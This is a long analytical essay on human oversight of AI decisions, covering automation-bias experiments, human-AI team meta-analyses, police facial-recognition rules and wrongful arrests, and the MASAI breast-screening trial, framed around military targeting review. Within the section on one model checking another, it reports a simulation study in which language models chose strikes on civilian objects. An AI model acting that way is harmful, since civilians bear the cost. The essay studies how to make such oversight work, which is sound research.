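In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten rounds in which some of the aircraft's features were hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, after answering, they received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

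Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts a first answer about half the time. If participants seldom abandoned an answer that the adviser had confirmed, they gave way in nearly half of the disagreements. That is a lot of deference to random advice, but they had no way of knowing it was random. They also had little reason to trust their own answers, since on average they got only 53% of the practice rounds right.

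Reliance on the AI rose and then fell with familiarity. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that the people least familiar with AI switched answers 19% of the time after its advice, those in the middle up to 29%, and the most familiar 22%. They see a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate what they know. Factual knowledge of AI gave a similar pattern (22%, 25% and 16%), but the last figure is based on only the 25 participants who answered both knowledge questions correctly. These percentages combine switches that corrected a wrong answer with switches that abandoned a right one, so they don't measure how often people relied on the AI mistakenly.

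Every participant had to choose friend or enemy. A targeting team can also conclude that it has not identified the object, which should stop the attack. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with access to AI advice are less likely to say they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. One of its experiments gave 315 people six questions and let them decline to answer any. If the effect carries over to targeting, a rule that stops an attack when a reviewer admits doubt will become less reliable as soon as software offers an answer.

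### Deadlines, and who answers first

Harder rounds in the aircraft experiment raised switching by three or four percentage points, but they combined less time with better-hidden features, so they cannot isolate the effect of time. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) tested time pressure separately in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. They gave 316 online volunteers 20 minutes of logic puzzles about which medicine to prescribe to sick aliens. Some saw a 60-second countdown for each puzzle but could still answer after it ran out. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

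Some volunteers saw the AI's recommendation along with the puzzle. Others had to answer first, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. Choosing the best medicine scored 1 and choosing an acceptable one scored 0.5. The AI alone averaged 0.70. "Overreliance" is how often people gave the AI's answer when it was not the best.

| | Score, no clock | Seconds | Overreliance | Score, with clock | Seconds | Overreliance |
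|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| AI shown first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

The AI helped people most when they were in a hurry, but they also followed its mistakes most then. Under time pressure, people who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation were less likely to repeat its mistakes but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. At these speeds, one reviewer would finish about 520 cases in an eight-hour day instead of 700.

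The extra time did not produce significantly better scores. People who had committed to an answer probably rejected some good advice along with the bad. Swaroop and colleagues note that experts may pay less attention to a recommendation after working out their own answer. Answering first is therefore most useful when following a wrong recommendation does much more harm than ignoring a right one, as when the recommendation is to attack.

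Other experiments seem to show the opposite effect of time. In work by Cao and colleagues, summarised by Swaroop and colleagues, participants always answered before seeing the AI's answer, and giving them less time to revise usually made them rely on the AI less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, also cites evidence that people with more time were more likely to drop their first decision and accept the AI's. All these results could be explained by people in a hurry keeping whichever answer they met first, the AI's or their own. If so, a short deadline protects a reviewer's independent judgment once it is recorded, but also makes a mistaken judgment harder to correct.

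People may keep rushing once a deadline is gone. In another experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 volunteers alternated between five-minute shifts with and without a clock. After working against the clock, they kept working quickly without it. A targeting staff that always trains at maximum speed might also rush when it has no deadline.

People who overrelied on the AI in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second. On hard puzzles under time pressure, answering before seeing the AI's recommendation raised this group's accuracy from 55% to 70%, while the others gained little and took longer. This exploratory analysis suggests that an organisation could test its reviewers and require the slower procedure only for those who overrely on AI.

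### From volunteers to trained staff

Two experiments used people closer to the real work of approving air strikes than the participants who solved alien puzzles for $7. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to work out the answer, they estimate that cadets switched to wrong AI advice 8% of the time and the comparison group 18%.

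Military training may explain the difference, and the estimate adjusts for practice scores and knowledge of AI. But the cadets had also chosen an army career, fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, and those who did took it in 2025, three years after the public. They were still students, with no experience of reviewing hundreds of real nominations.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of rounds, but the true rate is probably lower. Four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so 702 people with five easy rounds each should have produced about 1,560 easy rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. In those rounds, participants who were right and kept their answer would count as having rejected the AI's advice.

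Rejecting good advice can still be disastrous. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

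The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But doctors also need to know whether a sample exceeds 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. On that question, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), and from a wrong answer to a right one after right advice in only 29. An AI can therefore improve estimates on average and still do harm near the threshold that determines the next step.

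The rate of these harmful switches stayed at 7% under the countdown, but their average error rose from 19 to 28 percentage points. With only 19 cases in each group, the increase could easily be due to chance. Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the AI, because people sometimes judge the same image differently two weeks later. The evidence that participants relied more on the AI under the countdown is stronger, and those with more experience relied on it less.

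These experiments support the claim that training and experience reduce automation bias without eliminating it. They don't measure the error rate of a targeting staff, so we can't assume the 7% holds for the 20-second reviews that an officer described in Gaza. The machines in these tasks gave wrong or inferior answers about 40% to 50% of the time, which gives people a reason to stay alert. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found more automation bias when machines were consistently very accurate than when their accuracy varied. Staff who see one error in a hundred may therefore do worse than the volunteers.

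*Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that participants deliberated longer when more was at stake, yet tended to defer to the AI's wrong answers more often. The seriousness of the work therefore may not make staff more careful.

The biggest difference between the experiments and Minab is the evidence on the screen. In the puzzles and the easier aircraft rounds, people could see everything they needed to catch the machine's mistake, but in Minab the displayed record was itself wrong. The experiments measure whether people use evidence they already have, and provide almost no information about whether reviewers would look for more.

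### Whether people and machines do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), but did 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. When the task was to decide between fixed options, as in most review work, they did 0.27 worse.

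The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. One research team ran the same design on three tasks, two of which show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

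Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. This could weaken human review as AI improves, because people may become least able to judge AI's answers on the tasks where it most outperforms them.

People using newer AI still do worse, on average, than the better of people or AI alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no clear effect either way in its studies from 2022 and 2023, which could have been an early sign of improvement. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI and found that people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better of people or AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers had tested the AI alone.

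The results in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) look more encouraging. People performed 16 percentage points better when working with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 24 points better with GPT-4o. These gains are relative to people working alone, so they agree with the positive findings of the meta-analyses without contradicting the negative ones. The paper attributes successful collaboration to drawing information out of the AI, checking it for errors and relying on it to the right degree, skills that an organisation could teach.

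Learning requires feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most of them left out features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether they had been right. Studies that gave this feedback had somewhat better results, though the evidence is tentative. Reviewers of military targets often get no such feedback either, because armed forces seldom compare their predictions with what happened.

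The evidence on explanations is mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 one they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on the AI mostly when its predictions were wrong, and accuracy did not improve. Evidence that reviewers can verify is probably more useful to them than a fluent explanation.

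A human check may still be useful when the machine is better, because these analyses mostly measure overall performance and a check may have a narrower purpose. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 900 of them correctly, and a reviewer who can only reject targets removes 60 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones. The share of correct decisions falls from 90% with the software alone to 87% with the reviewer. But the number of wrong targets that get through falls from 100 to 40, which most people would consider well worth the loss in overall accuracy.

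### Limits on two kinds of error

A single accuracy score therefore combines two kinds of error that a commander most needs to tell apart. *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate limit on each. "Counterfactual harm" occurs when the machine undermines a person's right answer, and a failure of "complementarity" occurs when it does not supply a right answer the person lacks.

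In the simplest version, the person lists some possible answers, *H*, and the machine responds with its own list, *C*. If *Y* is the true answer, the requirements are

P(*Y* not in *C*, given *Y* in *H*) ≤ ε

P(*Y* in *C*, given *Y* not in *H*) ≥ 1 − δ

The user chooses ε and δ. Listing every possible answer would meet both requirements but be useless, so the method also searches for the shortest list that meets them.

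For longer conversations, the system adjusts after each case. If the machine left out a true answer that the person had suggested, the system becomes less likely to drop the person's suggestions; otherwise it becomes slightly more likely to drop them. Noorani and colleagues prove that the average error rate after *T* cases is at most ε + (1 + η)/(η*T*), where ε is the error limit and η is the size of the adjustment. The proof makes no assumptions about how people behave. With η = 0.1, the average error rate can exceed the limit by up to 1.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases, but by up to 22 points after 50, so the guarantee means little at the start of a campaign.

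The rate in this version also covers all cases, not just those in which the person was right. A 5% limit allows 50 harmful errors in 1,000 cases. If the person was right in only 500 of those cases, the machine could undermine one in ten of those correct answers.

Fifty volunteers tried the system in 1,000 rounds of counting shapes. In each round, they saw a cluttered picture for one second and guessed a range of three numbers. An AI that had analysed a degraded copy of the picture then gave its own list of numbers, and the volunteers looked again for half a second and revised their range. Under one setting, people whose first range included the right number dropped it 5.1% of the time when the AI's list included it and 35.3% of the time when the list did not. Under another, people whose first range missed the right number added it 35.8% of the time when the AI's list included it and 6.4%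 of the time when the list did not.

Hard pictures may have confused both the AI and the person, which would exaggerate these differences. But Noorani and colleagues also randomly assigned people to stricter or looser limits, and the stricter limits led to fewer abandoned answers and more recoveries. Even so, when the AI offered the right number, people failed to adopt it nearly two-thirds of the time.

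The method requires the true answer after every case. That is easy to get when the task is counting shapes, and hospitals can often find it out later, but an army often can't, especially for targets it rejected. Without those answers the system can't adjust, though the two limits would still be useful for scoring reviewers in an exercise.

### One model checking another

Human reviewers are slow and sometimes too trusting, so a second model could check the first instead. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested whether language models follow the rules such a checker would have to apply. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose military actions over several turns in 90 simulated crises.

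All three models chose to attack civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The benchmark assigned civilian casualty values to the attacks the models chose, and the average value rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

Newer models have superseded all three, so these rates are weak evidence of what a current model would do. Drinkall also tested ordinary commercial versions and does not claim to predict how military ones would behave. The models were choosing attacks rather than reviewing them, and a model that proposes a bad attack might still flag it as bad when asked.

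The differences between models probably matter more than the rates. If two models allow different amounts of civilian harm, a commander who picks one as a checker is also setting a casualty threshold, perhaps without realising it. The rise over time suggests giving the checker each case without the history that may have made earlier harm seem normal. But a checker without that history can't detect cumulative damage like that in Raqqa, so someone else would need to track the total.

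Agreement between models is also weak evidence. AI agents carried out the 2026 meta-analysis, and a second agent from a different model family audited samples of their work and largely agreed. But Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different families may make similar errors, and that agreement does not establish accuracy. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the same point about people and machines that rely on the same literature or data. Two models given the old database entry for Minab would both have classified the school as a naval building.

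A different source of evidence is therefore more useful than a different model. Giving the second model the evidence without the first model's conclusion would probably also help, as with people who answer before seeing a machine's recommendation, although those experiments tested only people. A command could test whether a second model adds anything by planting 100 known errors and comparing which ones each model misses. If both miss the same ten, the second model adds nothing, but if each misses a different ten, together they catch all 100.

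## Police facial recognition: requiring separate evidence before an arrest

Many American police departments that use facial recognition have written rules that treat a match as a lead and require officers to find evidence from another source before making an arrest. Officers have often ignored these rules, although they usually had weeks or months to follow them.

### How a search finds a lookalike

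An officer starts with a picture of an unknown person (the probe image), often a still from a security camera. A program turns the face into a set of numbers, compares it with the photos in a database and ranks the most similar ones. An examiner then reviews these candidates and may choose one as a lead. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes how a Michigan state examiner picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of candidates after someone stole watches from a shop. She later testified that she "loved" his facial hair growth pattern and the thickness of his lips. Detroit police arrested Williams, but the thief was another man.

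A larger database of faces makes a close but wrong match more likely. In a room of ten people, the person nearest to you in height may differ by an inch, but in a full stadium somebody will be almost exactly your height. If a program wrongly accepts an innocent person's photo at a rate *f*, say once in every 100,000 comparisons, the chance of at least one false match among *N* photos is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ.

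| Photos in the database | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 250,000 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |

The middle row is about the size of the St. Louis system, which holds more than 250,000 mug shots. A larger database is also more likely to include the offender, which is why police want one. But suppose a database of this size includes the offender in half of all searches, and the program finds the offender in 90% of those. If the program makes one false match per 100,000 comparisons, 100 searches would produce 45 correct matches and about 250 false ones, so only about 15% of the matches would be right.

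The error rate of facial recognition in police work is unknown. The software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photos, but Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told the Post that nobody has independently tested it the way police use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list of possible matches. Federal tests in 2019 found that some programs misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as white men. The most accurate programs now show very small differences between groups, according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*, though police may not be using those programs.

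### Detroit's rule

Williams sued, and in June 2024 Detroit settled for $300,000 and a set of binding procedures. They appear in full in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). A case has to pass several stages:

1. **Request.** Officers may ask for a search only when investigating a robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion. The examiner must reject the request if the probe image is too poor. Officers may not search with live or recorded video, only with still images.
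2. **Match.** If an examiner finds a lead, a second examiner and a supervisor must also sign off on it.
3. **Report.** The examiners must disclose anything that makes the result less reliable, such as bad light or edits to the image. They must also say how many other photos of the same person the database contains.
4. **Separate evidence.** The investigator must find independent, reliable evidence, such as DNA or phone records. A match is not enough for an arrest, and neither is a match plus a witness's choice from a line-up.
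5. **Approval.** Two commanding officers must approve in writing before the investigator makes an arrest or asks for a warrant.

The fourth stage, a stop rule, matters more than all the sign-offs. The two examiners and the supervisor compare the same pair of photos, so they may catch a careless comparison but will probably all accept a real lookalike. Detroit police said in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) that they had written a policy with "three independent sign offs" after Williams's arrest. The sign-offs apparently did not protect a woman who said that police had wrongly charged her with carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Police announced stricter rules in August 2023, after her allegation, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*.

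The disclosure about other photos is also useful, because an investigator who receives only the best picture can't know how the person's other pictures ranked. If the database holds six pictures of a man and the program ranks only one of them highly, the other five are evidence against the match.

One weakness of the rule is that it doesn't define "reliable" precisely. The police chief at the time said there must be other evidence that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime. Thousands of people in a city have the opportunity to rob a nearby shop, so an officer could meet that test with evidence that fits innocent people just as well, as the bags and jugs did in Kabul.

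Under the settlement, any violation of the rules is major misconduct, punishable by dismissal, and the court can enforce the agreement for four years. The police also had to audit arrests that followed facial recognition matches from 2017 to August 2023, and notify prosecutors of any made without independent evidence.

### The two-person rule in EU law

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires more people to check an identification, rather than more evidence. It covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people from their faces, voices or other bodily features without their active involvement. The European Commission gives the example of naming a burglary suspect from a security camera image. Unlocking a phone with your face is not covered.

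The European Commission's *Article 14* bars anyone from acting on such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This is less demanding than it sounds because, according to the explanatory text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, one of the two may be the person operating the system, both may work for the same organisation, and an automatic log of their decisions can be sufficient proof.

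The two-person requirement has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A national parliament can therefore exempt a police force, though the force cannot exempt itself. No similar exemption is available to a shop or stadium that uses such a system lawfully, even though a wrong match there is less likely to put someone in prison.

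The rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and the date is now 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Modulos, a company that sells AI compliance software, says systems on the market before then are exempt until their design changes significantly. Public authorities must bring theirs into line by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

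| | Detroit | EU Article 14(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must confirm a match | Two examiners and a supervisor | At least two competent people |
| Is separate evidence necessary? | Yes, before any arrest | No |
| Can a legislature exempt the police? | The rule makes no provision for it | Yes, if it considers the rule disproportionate |
| When it applies | Since 2024 | From December 2027, later for some existing systems |

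Each country's criminal law also limits when police may arrest someone, so European suspects don't depend on this article alone for protection. But as a check on a machine, the article has the same weakness as Detroit's sign-offs. Two people who separately study the same two photos can catch each other's careless mistakes, but a strong resemblance is likely to mislead both. "Separately verified" could mean that a second source is required, but the provision on logs suggests that two recorded opinions are enough.

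### Line-ups built around a match

Police often test a match by showing the suspect's photo to a witness among photos of other people. If the witness picks the suspect, that isn't independent evidence, because the program selected the suspect for looking like the offender and the witness is choosing on the same basis. This is a shared-source error, in which a real resemblance misleads both the program and the witness. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness mistakes, told the Post, "Of course they're going to pick him." The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties group whose lawyers helped represent Williams, calls the result a "rigged lineup".

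The value of a line-up as evidence depends on how police found the suspect, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose witnesses pick the offender 60% of the time when he is in the line-up. If police suspect an innocent man because of, say, a tip, he looks no more like the offender than the fillers do, and witnesses pick him 10% of the time. Witnesses are then six times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one. But if a facial recognition program selected the innocent man from 250,000 faces because he resembled the offender, witnesses might pick him 50% of the time. They would then be only 1.2 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one.

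In the example above, 15% of matches were right. If a witness is six times as likely to pick the suspect when he is guilty as when he is innocent, a pick raises the chance that the match is right to 52%, but if the witness is only 1.2 times as likely to do so, the chance rises only to 18%. The witness may be equally confident in both cases, so a detective can't tell them apart by asking "how sure are you?"

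Detroit therefore requires separate evidence before the line-up as well as before the arrest. The officer who shows the photos must not know which one is the suspect, and must show them one at a time. Nobody may tell the witness that a program was involved. Police may not use the photo that the search returned, but this rule probably helps little, because another photo of the same man will also look like the offender. The main benefit of separate evidence is that the case no longer depends on the line-up, where the suspect will still look like the offender.

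Maryland's law is less clear. It requires "additional, independently obtained evidence" to support a match, and the ACLU of Maryland has urged the state police to say explicitly that a line-up doesn't qualify. The ACLU is right to ask, because an officer could sincerely regard a witness's identification as independent of the computer's match.

### Trevis Williams, New York, 2025

In February 2025 a woman in Manhattan reported that a delivery man about 5 feet 6 inches tall had exposed himself to her. Two months later, police arrested Trevis Williams (no relation to Robert), who is 6 feet 2 and was about 70 pounds heavier than the man she described (The New York Times, 2025).

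The detective first sent a video to the police unit responsible for facial recognition, which found no match. A few hours later the detective recorded a possible match from a different unit in the Intelligence Division, according to the Legal Aid Society (2025), which provides lawyers to people who cannot afford them. The units may have searched different photos, so the first result did not prove the second wrong. But the disagreement needed an explanation before anyone acted, as did the conflict between the coordinates and the description in Kunduz.

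Police had Williams's mug shot from an unrelated arrest in a case that was later dropped. The search result carried a warning that it was not probable cause, the level of evidence American police need for an arrest. According to Futurism, detectives then put his photo in a line-up, the woman confidently picked him, and they treated her identification as probable cause. People of Color in Tech (2025) reports that all six men in the line-up were Black and had dreadlocks and facial hair. This was fair in that Williams didn't stand out, but she couldn't tell from photos of faces that he was eight inches too tall.

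The police could have compared his height with her description without leaving the office, because they had recently had him in custody. People seldom misjudge height by that much. His phone's location data placed him about 12 miles away at the time, driving from Connecticut to Brooklyn. He spent two days in jail, and the case ended only after the Legal Aid Society produced those data, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2025).

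### Christopher Gatlin and Jason Vernau

Christopher Gatlin's case shows that a slow investigation can also go wrong. In December 2020, two men badly beat a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis. After months without progress, a detective ran a facial recognition search on a blurry image of a man in a hood and a surgical mask, although the program needed a high-quality image, according to its manual. Gatlin was among several candidates the search returned.

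The guard had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing, but eight months after the attack, officers showed him six photos. He leaned towards choosing another man, but an officer encouraged him to imagine his last two choices in a stocking cap, and he then picked Gatlin. His identification was the only evidence in the complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. In 2024 a judge excluded the identification after watching the officers' video of it, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

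Police had found nothing to connect Gatlin with the platform. He owned a truck and rarely took the train. He believes he was at home that day but can't prove it, because nobody asked him until eight months later. Phone records or a receipt might have shown where he was if police had looked for them soon after the attack. Delay can therefore make a check impossible even when an investigation has plenty of time.

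Jason Vernau spent three days in jail after his arrest in Miami in July 2024. His case is unusual because the facial recognition program correctly identified him. Police wanted the person who had cashed a fraudulent $36,000 check, but a bank investigator had mistakenly sent them video of Vernau, who was in the same branch that day to cash a legitimate check for $1,500. A two-person rule would not have helped, because more trained examiners could only have confirmed that he was the man in the video. Police needed to compare the time on the video with the time of the transaction, or look at his bank account.

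### Whether police follow the rules

The Post identified 75 departments that use facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. The records from 17 departments did not show whether officers had tried to confirm the match. Fifteen of the other 23 departments, spread across 12 states, had arrested people without independent evidence, in most cases contrary to their own policies. One officer described an unconfirmed result as a "100% match".

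One improper arrest was enough to include a department among the 15, so the 65% is a share of departments, not of arrests. The 23 departments may not be typical, since they kept detailed records and released them. But the review is good evidence that a written rule alone often fails. When the Post published it, the public knew of eight wrongful arrests. By June 2026, more than a dozen were known, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. The true number is probably higher, because most states don't explicitly require police to disclose that they used the software.

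Police have a reasonable case for using facial recognition. They credit it with helping to solve many difficult crimes, including the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Investigators in that case also gathered phone locations and social media posts, and the investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions. RSN's *Does AI Lead Police to Ignore Contradictory Evidence?* describes the case of Andres Rafael Viola, in which prosecutors followed a match with images from his own devices and won a conviction. These successes support both the software and the rule that a match should be treated only as a lead, because the other evidence made the cases strong.

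Defenders also point out that police made similar mistakes long before AI. Mistaken witnesses have contributed to 986 American exonerations since 1989, more than a quarter of the total. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* blames lax police work, such as not checking alibis. Lax work does largely explain the arrests, but the software makes it more dangerous. Without the software, a detective would seldom come across a stranger who looks so much like the offender, and automation bias can make the detective less willing to doubt the result.

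The Post found four arrests in Florence, Kentucky, that were made without independent evidence. Louis Kelly, the prosecutor responsible for Florence, told the newspaper that officers must be free to use "common sense and available methods". Common sense is a poor safeguard against lookalikes, because people are not good at telling apart similar faces they don't know.

In these cases, officers probably stopped investigating because a match and a witness felt like enough and they expected no penalty for stopping there, not because they were short of time. Police sometimes have to find a kidnapper within hours, but they arrested Trevis Williams two months after the crime and Gatlin after eight months. Looking up a man's height takes minutes, and obtaining phone records may take days or weeks, so they had time for both.

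Florence police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud after a facial recognition match, and prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let him sue the detective, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. The judge also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which often shields American officials from paying damages. Florence's policy already said that a match was only a lead, but detectives there now risk being sued personally if they ignore it.

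## Breast cancer screening: allotting human readers by AI risk score

A Swedish team randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI, then waited two years to count the cancers that each method had missed. Researchers therefore know far more about AI in breast cancer screening than police departments know about facial recognition, since departments rarely know how often their matches are wrong.

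### Two readers for every mammogram

In European screening programmes, two trained readers normally examine every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader decides or the readers discuss the case until they agree. In Germany the two readers work independently, while in the Swedish region of Skåne the second can see the first's assessment.

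The evidence review for the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) pooled three older studies, in which single readers found 75% of cancers and pairs found 83%. If the second reader had independently caught 75% of the cancers the first missed, the pair would have found 94%. In practice, adding a second reader recovered only about a third of the missed cancers. Both readers study the same image, and some tumours barely show up on it. A reader who was right can also be overruled when the two discuss a case.

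Double reading takes a lot of work for this gain. In the Swedish trial's control group, radiologists did about 420 readings for each cancer they found.

### How the Swedish trial divided the work

The trial is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas on the image.

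Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, report how the cancers were distributed among the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

| Score | Examinations | Readers | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

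The second reader therefore worked on the 7% of examinations that contained 85% of the cancers found. The table can't show how many cancers the radiologists missed in the low-scoring group, where they had less help.

Radiologists knew the score from the start but saw the marks only after reading the images themselves. They could take any difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists, and they made the final decision on every recall. If the software failed to produce a score, the examination went to ordinary double reading. American analysts stop estimating civilian harm once they rate a target "low", but in MASAI one radiologist still read the images when the score was at its lowest.

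The trial also had a stop rule. Once about 80,000 women had joined, the researchers checked whether single reading was causing radiologists to miss cancers. They could have halted the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen from the usual 5 per 1,000 women to 3. The rate was 6.1, so they continued.

### What the trial found

A computer assigned each woman to a group after her images were taken, so the radiologists could not steer easy cases towards the AI. Between April 2021 and December 2022 it assigned 105,934 women, 19 of whom the researchers later excluded. The counts below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), except the last three rows, which come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

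| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. But finding more cancers is not always good for patients. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and a program especially good at spotting those would lead to unnecessary treatment while appearing successful.

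Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. They matter most because they generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, and because they reveal mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed, since a woman who gets the all-clear usually has no further tests.

The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Before the trial, the researchers set a limit of 20% more interval cancers in the AI group. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a margin of error from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI narrowly passed. The trial showed that radiologists could do 44% fewer readings without a large increase in interval cancers, which is impressive, but it did not show that AI reduces them.

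AI helped radiologists find 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next round. Chance may explain part of the gap. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at that round, and finding them earlier may make treatment easier, but others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues report that 23 of the additional cancers were "in situ", meaning they had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue. The AI group did not have more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. The "share of cancers caught" counts every harmless cancer found as a success, so it may overstate the benefit of AI.

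The trial changed two things at once, the number of readers and the help they received. The marks probably explain much of the increase in detection, and the risk scores probably explain most of the time saved, but the results don't show how much each contributed. A hospital that used the scores to assign readers but didn't show them the marks might therefore save the same time and find fewer cancers than the trial did. The trial also used only one AI program, one brand of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists at a single reading centre.

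As of July 2026, the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest adding AI to double reading but advise against replacing two readers with one reader and AI. The guidelines rate the certainty of the evidence for both recommendations as very low. MASAI falls between these two approaches, because it kept the second reader only for the riskiest cases.

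### Whether the radiologists were really checking

The program flagged the highest-scoring 1% of examinations, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them, which is good evidence that they did not simply approve the program's flags. The Israeli military has not published a rejection rate of this kind for Lavender. In the interim results, 136 of the 189 flagged women recalled had cancer. Recalling all 490 flagged women would have meant 301 more recalls.

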